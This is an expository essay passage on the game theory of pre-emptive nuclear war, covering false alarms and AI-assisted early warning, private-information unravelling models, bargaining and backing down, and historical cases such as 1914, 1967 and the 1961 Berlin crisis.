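Software that detects a launch sooner raises R even if the standard of evidence stays the same, because the government has longer to respond. Its effect on B depends on how the government uses the extra time. If software cuts an eight-minute assessment to one minute, the government can spend the other seven minutes checking the warning or order its missiles to launch seven minutes earlier.

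In the earlier example, a government can check a warning by waiting for four independent readings and averaging them. This halves the scatter, so attacks stand out from noise twice as clearly. The table shows where the loop settles when both sides do this, again with a critical probability of 0.2.

| Each side's chance of attacking for reasons other than alarms | Total chance with one reading | Total chance with two readings | Total chance with four readings |
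|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 8.8% | 5.9% |

With four readings and a 2 per cent starting danger, R is 92 per cent and B is about half of 1 per cent, both better than with one reading. Software that got as much information from one reading as from four would have the same effect without the wait. But if faster machines lead both sides to act on the first reading, much of the benefit disappears.

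The readings must also be independent. In November 1979 several command centres displayed the same false attack because they shared a source, and the satellites were a useful check because their data came from elsewhere. Several AI systems trained on similar data might likewise agree because they share a flaw. No country has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train such systems on simulations, and in 1979 the operators mistook a simulation for a real attack.

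An enemy might exploit such flaws. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, false signals and corrupted data could mislead AI in nuclear command. According to the same article, AI could improve early warning if governments introduce it properly, but it could outpace human judgement without buffers and ways for people to intervene.

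If each side's software raised its alert level in response to the other's, each round of the loop could take seconds. Nobody would have the eight minutes that NORAD used in 1979, or time to telephone the other capital. Speed alone does not change where the alert levels settle, which depends on how strongly each side reacts. But if the levels keep rising, a delay between rounds gives people a chance to notice and stop the loop.

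Governments have mostly answered this worry by promising to keep people in control. The Modern War Institute notes that Washington and Beijing have each promised this more than once. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would help to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Russia has been less clear, and reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

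Herbert Lin of Stanford University has pointed out that these promises often leave unclear whether human control covers the assessment of early-warning data. This omission is serious in Schelling's model because a government fixes R and B when it decides what counts as evidence of an attack. If software makes that judgement, a president who must still approve every launch controls only the last step. He can reduce B by refusing to act on a false alarm, but he needs time and a source of information other than the system that raised the alarm.

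## Private doubts: how a peaceful outcome can unravel

In both of Schelling's models, each side knows h, the value of a successful surprise attack when peace is worth 1. In the first model, each also knows how likely the other is to attack when it should not. Real governments have to estimate these things privately and guess at each other's estimates. Economists who added these private doubts found the spiral that Schelling had looked for among calculating players, and it can occur without false alarms.

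### The next most worried government

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied two governments that must each decide whether to build a new weapon without seeing the other's choice. They say the model can also describe a decision to attack. If neither government builds, each gets 0. A government that builds loses c, an amount that only it knows and that can include political or moral reluctance as well as money. If it builds and its rival does not, it also gains an advantage worth µ. If its rival builds and it does not, it loses d, which is more than the highest possible value of c.

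Most governments in the model have a c above µ. They would like best for neither side to build, but they would build if they were sure that the rival was going to. A government with a c below µ builds whatever it expects. If p is the chance that the rival builds, building is the better choice when

c < (1 − p) × µ + p × d.

Suppose that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, that µ is 2 and that d is 120. Then 2 per cent of governments truly prefer to build. A government that faces a 2 per cent chance of its rival building should build if its own c is below 4.4. So at least 4.4 per cent of governments build, which gives those with a c below 7.1 a reason to build, and then those below 10.4. After 13 steps, every government builds. Each of the two rivals can work through the steps in advance, so both build at once, even though there is a 96 per cent chance that neither truly preferred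 to.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the unravelling is complete if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c,

where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or less. The left side is what a government can expect to lose by not building if every government readier to build than itself does so. If this loss is never smaller than the cost of building, each type in turn has a reason to join in. Universal building is then the only equilibrium, however small µ is, as long as it is above zero. In the example, F(c) × d is 1.2 times c, so the condition holds.

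A wide enough gap in c between the aggressive few and everyone else can stop the unravelling. If 2 per cent of governments have a c below 2 and the rest have one between 50 and 100, the danger they pose justifies building only for governments with a c below 4.4, and none of the rest have one that low. Universal building is still an equilibrium, but so is restraint by the 98 per cent.

Schelling's first game has a similar gap. Each player either attacks for no good reason or has payoffs that everybody knows, and there is no intermediate type who would become afraid and make others afraid in turn. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about political scientist Andrew Kydd's model, which includes only greedy states and states that seek security.

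The doubt must also be mutual. If both sides know that one government's c is 30, that government can hold back despite a 2 per cent danger. Its rival knows this, so it holds back too, unless it is one of the aggressive few.

### What talk can do

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk helps, even though promises look worthless in this game because every government wants its rival to hold back and would say whatever achieved that. Their equilibrium is less obvious than one in which the governments least inclined to hold back call themselves hawks and the others do not. In that simpler case, the unravelling would still be complete.

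Each side first says either "dove" or "hawk". Governments with high costs of building say "dove" and mean it. Those with the lowest costs also say "dove" but build anyway, and those with slightly higher costs say "hawk". If both sides say "hawk", both hold back. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", both hold back unless at least one is lying.

The governments that care most about matching the other side's choice say "hawk". They accept more arms races in return for knowing what the rival will do. Because they identify themselves, the governments that say "dove" have a gap between the liars and the sincere, and this gap stops the unravelling.

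With the numbers in the first example, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give a 55 per cent chance that neither side builds if the two can talk, compared with zero if they can't. If µ is 0.02, so that only one government in 5,000 truly prefers to build, the chance rises to 93 per cent. But talk also means that a sincere dove sometimes holds back while a liar arms. Baliga and Sjöström treat Britain's 1913 proposal for a "naval holiday" with Germany as the act of a sincere dove, and Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as the act of an insincere one. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

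Talk does not always help, even in theory. Both sides can ignore what they hear, and then everyone builds again. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot remove a danger caused by false alarms. Nor does it help, as in Schelling's game, if a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace.

### A small error about a shared number

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a government learns nothing about its rival's reluctance from its own. Its estimate of the value of a surprise attack does give it some information about its rival's estimate, because both sides are trying to estimate the same thing, which depends on the weapons of both. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied games of this kind, where each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error.

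Schelling's payoffs show how much such an error can matter. If we ignore mistaken attacks for now, holding back is right when the chance that the other side will attack is below 1 − h. Suppose h is the same for both sides, and each side's estimate may be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction.

A side whose estimate is above 1 attacks whatever it expects the other to do. A side whose estimate is 0.99 would rather have peace, but it will hold back only if the chance of being attacked is at most 1 per cent. The chance that the other side's estimate is above 1 is one in eight, so the side at 0.99 attacks too. The same reasoning makes a side attack at any estimate down to 0.984. Because both sides can work this out, the threshold for attacking falls further, to 0.969 and then to 0.955.

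Suppose the unravelling stopped at 0.8, so that each side attacked if its estimate was above 0.8 and held back if it was below. A side whose estimate is exactly 0.8 knows only that the other's is as likely to be higher as lower, so it puts the chance of being attacked at one half. It can tolerate a chance of only 0.2, so it attacks. The unravelling therefore continues until a side at the threshold can tolerate an even chance of attack, which happens when 1 − h is one half, at h = 0.5.

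So restraint survives only if h is below 0.5, the value Schelling used in his examples. If both sides knew h exactly, and each knew that the other knew it, peace would be an equilibrium for any h up to 1.

In the earlier example with losses of 20, 60 and 100 million people, h is two thirds, so with small private errors both sides attack. If both protected their weapons better, so that striking first cost 35 million lives and being struck first cost 85 million, h would be 0.42 and both would hold back.

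Mistaken attacks lower the limit on h further. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, a side at the margin puts the chance that the other will attack at 60 per cent, which is the 20 per cent plus half of the remaining 80. It holds back only if h is below 0.4. Schelling's first case had the same chance of a mistake and an h of 0.5, so small private errors would make both sides attack.

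The argument also works upwards from low values of h. If h is below zero, holding back is better even for a side that is certain of being attacked. A side with an estimate slightly above zero can count on many of its possible rivals to hold back, so it holds back too, and the same reasoning extends up to 0.5. Peace is therefore the only equilibrium below that value.

The result depends on assuming that both extremes are possible, though neither has to be likely. If h could never be above 1, nothing would start the unravelling. If h could never be below zero, mutual attack would remain an equilibrium at every value of h. The calculation also assumes that the two errors are independent, that each side knows how accurate the other's estimates are, and that each side thought a wide range of values about equally likely before making its estimate. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) shows that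 this last assumption matters less and less as the errors shrink. The paper's worked example concerns two investors, but its payoffs have the same structure as Schelling's, with 1 − h in place of the return on the investment.

Game theorists call the surviving outcome risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the outcome reached when each player chooses as if the other were equally likely to take either action. As Morris and Shin point out, a player who assumes even odds and picks the better option will therefore act the same way as one who has followed the whole chain of reasoning.

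### Accurate knowledge and common knowledge

Better estimates do not stop the unravelling. If the errors are a tenth as large, the first step reaches down only to 0.998, and the unravelling takes many more steps. But a side at the margin still knows only that the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so the limit is still 0.5.

Suppose that h is really 0.7 and that both estimates are exactly right, but each side knows only that its own could be wrong by up to 0.01. Each is then sure that h is at most 0.71, and so that peace is better than a successful surprise attack. But A has to allow for the possibility that B's estimate is 0.72, in which case B would think that h might be as high as 0.73. Each further layer of "A knows that B knows" adds 0.02 to the highest value of h that has to be allowed for. That value stays below 1 for 15 layers and passes it at the sixteenth.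 If the errors are at most 0.001, it stays below 1 for 150 layers and passes it at the next.

A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. When h is between 0.5 and 1, the peaceful equilibrium depends on common knowledge of h, and even very accurate private knowledge is not enough. Two governments might still attack if their intelligence services had each secretly arrived at the same correct figure for h. They could hold back if inspectors from both countries read out the figure in the same room.

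### When more weapons keep the peace

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, used this approach to ask whether arming both sides makes peace easier to keep. In their model, two groups decide each period whether to attack, and peace lasts until one does. The paper distinguishes two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a group gains by attacking a rival that is sure to be peaceful. The pre-emptive motive is what it gains by attacking instead of waiting when the rival is sure to attack.

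If both groups know the value of peace exactly, only the predatory motive matters. More weapons on both sides increase the attacker's losses even when an attack succeeds, so they always help to deter one. If each group instead sees the value of peace with a small private error, the sum of the two motives must be below zero for peace to hold between equally armed groups. With Schelling's payoffs, the predatory motive is h − 1 and the pre-emptive motive is h, so h must again be below 0.5. The pre-emptive motive matters even when the errors are so small that one group almost never attacks while the other waits.

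More weapons can strengthen the motive to strike first, because they may hurt a group caught waiting much more than they hurt an attacker. The table uses invented losses, in millions of lives, with zero loss under peace. Peace survives private errors if the loss from striking first is greater than the extra loss from being caught waiting.

| Each side's weapons | Loss from striking first | Loss in a simultaneous war | Loss from being struck first | Extra loss from being caught waiting | Can peace survive private errors? |
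|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|:---:|
| Few | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| More, but vulnerable | 20 | 60 | 100 | 40 | No |
| Many, and secure | 90 | 95 | 100 | 5 | Yes |

With full common knowledge, peace would be an equilibrium in all three rows. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that very destructive weapons such as nuclear bombs will typically deter, while intermediate ones such as semi-automatic guns may destabilise. Their conclusion about very destructive weapons depends on assuming that the gain from pre-empting is smallest when arsenals are very large. That is reasonable if enough weapons survive any attack, but a huge arsenal parked on 30 airfields could belong in the middle row.

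They also find that unequal rivals can sometimes keep a peace that equal ones could not. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side would gain little by launching one, so neither has much reason to pre-empt. The weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to deter an unprovoked attack.

### Who sees what

All these results depend on what each side can see, and it is hard to say which assumptions fit two real governments. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, where the two costs are unrelated, restraint unravels only when there is a lot of uncertainty. If each government is nearly sure that the other's cost is close to 50, restraint remains an equilibrium. In a global game, both sides estimate the same number, and a tiny error in those estimates is enough because a side at the margin cannot tell which of them has the higher one. Real rivals are probably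 unsure about both each other's motives and how well an attack would work.

Public information complicates matters further. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve, that private estimates have a standard deviation of σ, and that both sides also see one published estimate with a standard deviation of τ. Morris and Shin show that there is a single equilibrium, whatever the published figure, only if

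σ² × (σ² + τ²) ÷ [τ⁴ × (σ² + 2τ²)] ≤ 2π.

If σ is 0.03 and τ is 0.1, the condition holds, but the limit on h need not be 0.5. If the published estimate of h is 0.6, each side holds back only if its best estimate, after combining the two sources, is below about 0.18. If the published estimate is 0.4, the limit rises to about 0.82. The published estimate has a weight of only 8 per cent in each side's best estimate, but it moves the limit this much because each side knows that the other has seen it too.

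If the published estimate becomes more accurate, with τ at 0.05, the condition fails. Even with a published h of 0.6, both sides could then hold back at almost any h below 1, or attack at almost any h above zero. The peaceful equilibrium returns, but the governments may not choose it. If better spying improves the private estimates while the published one stays the same, the condition can hold again, and a peaceful equilibrium may disappear.

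Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this dependence on relative accuracy among the criticisms of the theory. They also acknowledge that nobody may know what the "noisy" signals are in real life. In financial markets, prices can act as a public signal that the players themselves create. Between nuclear rivals, a visible alert or an openly cancelled exercise might do the same, with good or bad effects.

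Governments could try to create common knowledge by telling each other their estimates. But under Schelling's payoffs, even a side that means to attack gains if the other holds back, so each has a reason to understate h. Morris and Shin find that players in a game with the same structure cannot reach the best outcome by telling the whole truth, though talk that reveals part of it may help. Evidence that both sides can check together avoids this problem.

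The 0.5 limit is also a result for two players with two choices each. Morris and Shin describe a game with two players and four choices each in which the outcome depends on the exact pattern of the errors, however small they are. Besides attacking or holding back, a government in a crisis can usually raise its alert level, threaten or make concessions.

When rivals can make concessions, mutual fear may not escalate. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) analysed a bargaining game in which a more aggressive rival makes a government more aggressive only if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a government that expects its rival to fight has more reason to back down.

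## Bargaining, backing down, and how rarely pre-emptive war has happened

Besides attacking or waiting to be attacked, a government in a crisis can usually offer its rival a settlement or give up whatever the two are quarrelling over. Most of the models so far leave out settling and backing down, so they may overstate the chance of war. History seems to support this, because governments have very rarely gone to war out of fear that the other side was about to strike.

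### A settlement that neither side would break

Two states could agree beforehand to whatever settlement a war would produce, and both would avoid the losses of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) concluded that an explanation of war must show not only why an attack looked attractive to a rational government, but also why the two sides failed to find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

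He treated a dispute as the division of something worth 1 in total, which the winner of a war would get to divide as it liked. Let F be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and S its chance if state B attacks first. A will keep to a settlement only if its share is at least F minus its cost of war, which is what it could expect from attacking. B makes the same comparison, so A's share can be no more than S plus B's cost of war. A share that satisfies both exists only if

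F − S < A's cost of war + B's cost of war.

The left side is how much a state increases its chance of winning by striking first instead of second. It is the same for both states, because any increase in A's chance of winning lowers B's by the same amount.

Suppose that A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A wins a war 90 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 30 per cent if it strikes second, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from attacking first, so it wants a share of at least 0.7. B wins 70 per cent of the time if it strikes first, so it can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and wants at least that much. Together they want at least 1.2, which is more than there is to divide.

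Both would still be better off with a settlement. If they attacked at the same time and A won 60 per cent of such wars, A could expect 0.4 and B 0.2, whereas a settlement could give A 0.6 and B 0.4. But A could then get 0.7 by attacking first, and B could get 0.5 by doing the same, so each would want to break the settlement before the other did.

The table shows how the range of workable settlements changes with the size of the first-strike advantage and the cost of war. The first row is the case above, and all the figures are invented.

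| A's chance of winning if first | A's chance of winning if second | Cost of war to each side | Least share A will accept | Largest share B will let A have | Settlements both would keep |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | A gets between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.75 | A gets between 0.35 and 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.3 | Any division |

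In the last row, a war costs each side as much as the whole prize is worth. No first-strike advantage can then rule out a settlement, because the advantage is a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and the combined costs are 2. Rivals with secure nuclear forces are in this position in almost any dispute, but rivals with vulnerable forces may not be. The costs in the condition are those a side bears when it attacks, and an attack that destroyed most of the enemy's weapons would reduce those costs while raising the attacker's chance of winning.

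### Why better information would not help

In the first row, A and B know each other's chances, costs and motives exactly. Inspectors who read out a shared figure could save the peace in the previous section, but here they would only confirm that each side gains by attacking. The two sides have no way to commit themselves, that is, to make a promise that they will still want to keep, or have to keep, when the time comes.

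Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than fight in the open. A good sheriff could enforce peace between the gunslingers, but states have no authority above them to do the same. In many other games, players cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating, but here the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to retaliate. An arrangement that bound both sides would solve the problem, and one might be possible between AI systems.

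Fearon counts private information as a separate cause of war, though a first-strike advantage can make this problem worse. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew much more about the Russian forces in the region than Russia knew about Japan's, and the Russians refused concessions because they thought themselves far stronger. The Japanese might have received a better offer if they had explained how they expected to win. But simply announcing that they could win would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how in detail would have helped the Russians prepare.

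Preventive war also comes from a failure of commitment. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely offer generous terms today, but it can't commit itself to keeping them once it has the power to demand more. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive war and pre-emptive attacks that arise from first-strike advantages.

Fearon's condition applies when striking first improves a side's chance of winning. He found that a first strike that only reduces the attacker's own losses narrows the range of settlements but never eliminates it. Suppose that A wins 55 per cent of the time whoever strikes first, and that war losses are 0.1 for an attacker and 0.8 for a victim. Each side would much rather strike first than be struck, but if A's share is 0.55, neither gains by attacking, because each would expect to win only what it already has and would lose 0.1 in the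 fighting.

These two cases match Schelling's two ranges of h. The gunslingers prefer a successful murder to peace, so their h is above 1. The man and the burglar on the stairs have an h below 1, and each would hold back if he were sure the other would too. Fearon thought this second situation would be "easily resolved by communication", and he found it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach peace if coordination were the only problem.

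He was probably too confident, because small private errors about h can undermine such a peace. Two governments that share their facts can coordinate fairly easily, but much of the difficulty is in sharing facts about secret weapons.

Fearon also doubted that the extreme case in the first row of the table has caused many wars. Leaders would have to believe that one side would always want to attack, however the two sides resolved their quarrels. European leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but he did not find even them reasoning this way, and they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then.

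He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of settlements. In the second and third rows of the table, the middle of the range gives A 0.55. With no first-strike advantage, that settlement would hold despite an error of up to 0.2 in what either side thinks it could gain by attacking, but in the second row an error of more than 0.05 could break it.

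### Giving way

A settlement needs both sides to agree, but one side can end many crises alone by backing down. Powell (1989) examined this kind of interaction in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, well before he wrote about commitment. He reconsidered the usual argument that a pre-emptive strike may seem the least bad option if striking first has an advantage and war seems likely enough. He studied games that are completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and identified four general conditions that ensure stability. He concluded that the usual argument focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors.

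A simplified, invented game shows how this is possible. Two states take turns. On its turn, a state can attack, back down or press on, which passes the turn to its rival. A state that backs down loses 10 and ends the crisis. A state that strikes first loses 70, because the victim's surviving forces retaliate, and the state it strikes loses 100.

A state that expects an attack on the next turn would rather strike first than wait, since it would lose 30 less. But it would much rather back down than do either. Attacking is therefore never its best move, whatever it expects its rival to do. Its rival is in the same position, and each can work this out about the other, so neither has any reason to fear a deliberate attack.

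In this game, a state backs down if it is sure that it would otherwise be attacked, whereas in Schelling's first game it would have attacked. Many real crises probably resemble the game with the option to back down, since a government can usually withdraw a demand or halt an advance. An index like Kent's would be 0.7 for these two states whether or not they could back down.

The game is peaceful partly because backing down ends the danger. Suppose instead that the rival might still attack a state that has backed down, with probability r. The expected loss from backing down rises to 10 + 90r, and striking first becomes the better choice when r is above two thirds. This is Ellsberg's critical risk formula with the value of backing down in place of the value of peace. The government now has to estimate the chance of an attack despite a concession, which ought to be lower than the chance of an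 attack in general if the rival was acting out of fear or wanted only what was in dispute.

If vulnerable forces reduce the loss from striking first from 70 to 20, an r above 11 per cent is enough to make attacking the better choice. If backing down would mean a loss of 30, perhaps because the government would lose an important ally or fall from power, the government prefers to attack even when r is zero.

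A state also needs time to back down, and its rival has to notice that it has. There may not be time for either if a false alarm has to be answered within minutes, and a subordinate who fires without orders gives leaders no chance to offer concessions first. Both states may also hold out for many turns, each hoping the other will yield first, which leaves more time for false alarms and unauthorized attacks.

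The possibility of backing down is therefore a good reason to doubt that every first-strike advantage is dangerous, but it is a weaker answer to Wohlstetter. Powell considered states that face devastating retaliation even after a successful first strike, whereas Wohlstetter argued that the United States could not count on being able to inflict such retaliation after being attacked.

A government that uses nuclear weapons to protect its allies faces a further difficulty, because its threats to attack are empty if attacking is never its best move. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, Wagner (1991) used game theory to examine the purpose of American and Soviet plans to attack each other's weapons. In his models, such a counterforce strategy convinces the adversary that the state might launch a nuclear attack as a last resort, though it does not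 allow the state to launch one with confidence. The models allow for incomplete information, so a government may be unsure how far its rival would go.

A small chance of being attacked can be enough to make a rival drop a demand. Suppose the rival would gain 4 by pressing the demand, gain nothing by dropping it, and lose 100 if attacked. If it is certain that the threat is empty, it presses the demand. If it puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, pressing is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100, or −1.2, so it does better to drop the demand. A state could create that 5 per cent chance by acquiring weapons that reduce what it would lose by striking first from 70 to 25, if its rival thinks there is one chance in 20 that the state would lose more than 25 by backing down.

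The same weapons also give the rival reason to fear an attack, because they raise the chance of one from zero to 5 per cent. That is too small to justify pre-emption if the rival's own forces are fairly secure, but the previous sections showed how a small initial danger can grow through false alarms or private doubts. Wagner's argument explains why sensible governments might deliberately accept some instability, which Powell's result alone does not.

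### Three wars in a century

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. According to Betts's *Striking First* (2003), Reiter counted only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack of June 1967.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher count than Reiter's three, but it combines pre-emptive wars with preventive ones. It covers 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars and classes between 19 and 33 per cent of them as one or the other, depending on the coding rules. Its best estimate is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars, and it finds that the share has risen since the nineteenth century. If Reiter's three were the only pre-emptive wars among the 79, they would make up less than 4 per cent, and the other 20 or so would be preventive.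 Betts also finds preventive wars common, at least judging by the reasons attackers give. Fearon too thought preventive motives more common than pre-emptive ones, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who considered every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 preventive in origin.

Attackers' stated reasons are poor evidence, though, because almost every government that starts a war calls it defensive. Which wars count as pre-emptive also depends on whether the definition requires a real threat. In *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, Kurtulus (2007) calls a war pre-emptive only if it forestalls an attack that was actually coming, and unintentional if the government only imagined the attack. The definition used here requires only that the attacker believed an attack was near. Kurtulus's definition would exclude wars that began with a false alarm, which are among those Schelling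 was trying to explain.

Most people regard Israel's attack in June 1967 as the clear case of pre-emptive war. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping and moved tens of thousands of troops into the Sinai peninsula. On 5 June the Israeli Air Force attacked airfields in Egypt, Syria and Jordan and, by Kurtulus's account, destroyed about 80 per cent of those countries' warplanes on the ground. Betts considers it the only pre-emptive war that was clearly right to fight. He argues that Israel could not wait because an Arab offensive might have cut the country in two within its pre-war borders, and because its economy could not have survived for long with so many reservists in uniform.

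The second reason is partly about time. A country that must soon send its reservists home will be weaker next month than it is today, and acting on that is closer to prevention than to fear of an attack that night. Kurtulus disputes the classification more thoroughly. He argues that a pre-emptive war requires an acute crisis with forces on high alert, vulnerable offensive weapons, and rough parity between the two sides' ability to attack. In his view, 1967 did not meet all three conditions, and the evidence on Israel's decision supports the same conclusion. Parity seems a strange requirement, since a side may fear attack from a much stronger or a somewhat weaker enemy. Whatever Israel expected Egypt to do, it attacked aircraft on open airfields, and their exposure made the attack both possible and attractive.

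The First World War is much more disputed. Betts treats it as the best example of the danger of pre-emption. The great powers' plans relied on rapid mobilisation and attack, so once one of them began to mobilise, the others had to follow or risk being caught unready. Fearon accepts that large perceived advantages in striking first left little room for a settlement, so a few costly signals of intent were enough to commit both sides. But he notes that leaders did not worry about these advantages until late in the crisis, and that until the end they had to weigh them against the political damage of appearing to be the aggressor. An important school of historians, associated with Fritz Fischer, argues that German leaders wanted the war, in which case pre-emption explains at most its timing.

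In Korea, China feared that American forces would move against it once they reached the Yalu River on its border. Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. China's fear may have been genuine, but it was about American ambitions and had little to do with weapons that either side might lose in a surprise attack. So even among the three cases, only one is a good example of vulnerable weapons giving a frightened government a reason to strike first. In another, that reason may have mattered late on, and in Korea it hardly appears.

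It contains no clear example of Schelling's full chain, in which a government attacks because it thinks the other side fears being attacked by it. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the causes of war call this the most common description of the problem and the least realistic. They suggest that states seldom see themselves as threats, and so seldom expect others to fear them.

Betts argues instead that pre-emption is rare because governments in a crisis can rarely tell whether the other side's preparations are aggressive or a response to fear, and they hesitate without better evidence. In the terms of the earlier sections, their estimate of the chance of attack stays below the critical probability. This fits the behaviour of most governments, but uncertainty alone does not imply hesitation, because in the models of private doubt it starts the unravelling.

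Under the explanation in the MIT notes, the chain of reasoning would stop earlier, because a government that can't imagine anyone fearing it never reaches the thought "he thinks that I am about to attack". This is only partly reassuring, since such a government will also fail to see why its own alert or new missiles frighten the other side.

Many scholars, following Robert Jervis, expect wars to be more frequent when military technology favours attack. Fearon examined this idea in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), and he gave a reason to doubt it in a 1995 article. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, a state that cares above all about survival may become more cautious.

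### Berlin, 1961

None of Reiter's cases involved a nuclear first strike. The 1961 Berlin crisis is a better test in that respect, because one side's long-range nuclear forces were highly vulnerable and the other side's leaders learned this.

After a tense meeting with Kennedy in Vienna in June, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pressed the Western powers over their position in West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014) recounts that on 20 July Kennedy and the National Security Council heard a briefing on the consequences of a nuclear war, and that Kennedy said afterwards, "And we call ourselves the human race." The briefing came from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that assessed every year how such a war would go. The subcommittee initially projected that the United States would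 prevail, and some of its studies assumed that the United States had launched first.

That summer and autumn the missile gap disappeared. The few Soviet intercontinental missiles in place were all on low alert at a single test site, according to The American Prospect (1994), while the United States had more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs.

Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's national security staff, examined what the United States might do with this advantage in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum of 5 September to the president's military adviser. He objected that the existing war plan, SIOP-62, was essentially a plan for a second strike, whose size depended on how much warning the Americans had received. The country might need a different plan if a false alarm or a Soviet feint drew its forces out of position, or if it wanted to strike first. For a first strike,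 Kaysen considered a small attack on the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces instead of the huge general attack in the existing plan.

A smaller attack would be harder for Soviet radar to detect, and it might leave Soviet leaders with cities to save and therefore a reason not to retaliate. But it would have to be almost perfect. If the Soviet Union kept its long-range weapons at 50 places and the attack had a 98 per cent chance of success at each, there would still be a 64 per cent chance that at least one survived, and the bombers from a single base might be enough to destroy several American cities.

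That calculation assumes that the Americans knew all 50 locations. In the same month as Kaysen's memorandum, the intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers. This was good news, but such a large revision also gave planners reason to wonder what the next one would add. An attack on the intercontinental forces also would not have removed the shorter-range Soviet weapons that could reach Western Europe.

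Fred Kaplan's article *JFK's First Strike Plan* (2001), which draws partly on documents that the National Security Archive obtained, shows that Kennedy and key officials briefly discussed proposals for a limited first strike on Soviet military targets if the crisis turned violent. The crisis did not reach that level of violence. In August, East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving through West Berlin and left the Western garrisons where they were. Nobody negotiated this as a settlement, but both sides could accept it more easily than a war. Bargaining and backing down helped avert war, much as Fearon and Powell would expect.

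The absence of an American attack is less of a problem for Wohlstetter and Schelling than it may seem, because vulnerability on one side alone does not produce reciprocal fear. In an invented example, the United States would have lost 10 by striking first and 40 by being struck first, giving it a critical probability of 0.25. The Soviet Union could destroy very little of the American force, so it might have lost 95 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. Because the Soviets would have gained almost nothing by striking first, the Americans had no strong reason to expect an attack, and the danger they faced was well below their critical probability.

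The more serious American motive for striking first was a fall in the value of peace, which Ellsberg included in his formula. If Soviet forces had overrun West Berlin, waiting might have looked much worse to Kennedy, and his staff studied a first strike for that contingency. Officials in a democratic government who did not want war still thought it worth working out how to disarm an enemy whose weapons were exposed, though their planning does not establish what they would have done if fighting had started.

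The United States had passed up a better opportunity before. According to Betts, the navy secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson all promoted a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and studies early in the Eisenhower administration considered one. The proposals never got very far. The Department of Defense's 2008 report *Historical Trends on Preemption* judged that the most important reason was probably a strong American moral aversion to starting wars. Such an aversion would raise Ellsberg's critical risk, but it is hard to say by how much, and some governments may not share it.

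### Reading a war that did not happen

A long run of crises without a nuclear war is to be expected if the balance is robust, but it is also quite likely, with luck, if the balance is dangerous. If each of ten serious nuclear crises carried a 0.1 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through all ten would be 99 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it would be 60 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should still, after ten crises without war, give the dangerous one a probability of 38 per cent.

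Betts counts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Strategic Air Command was on hair-trigger alert, among the cases that could have turned out like the First World War or worse. He takes this as a reason for leaders not to pre-empt, but it also means that the peaceful outcome does not prove the danger was small.

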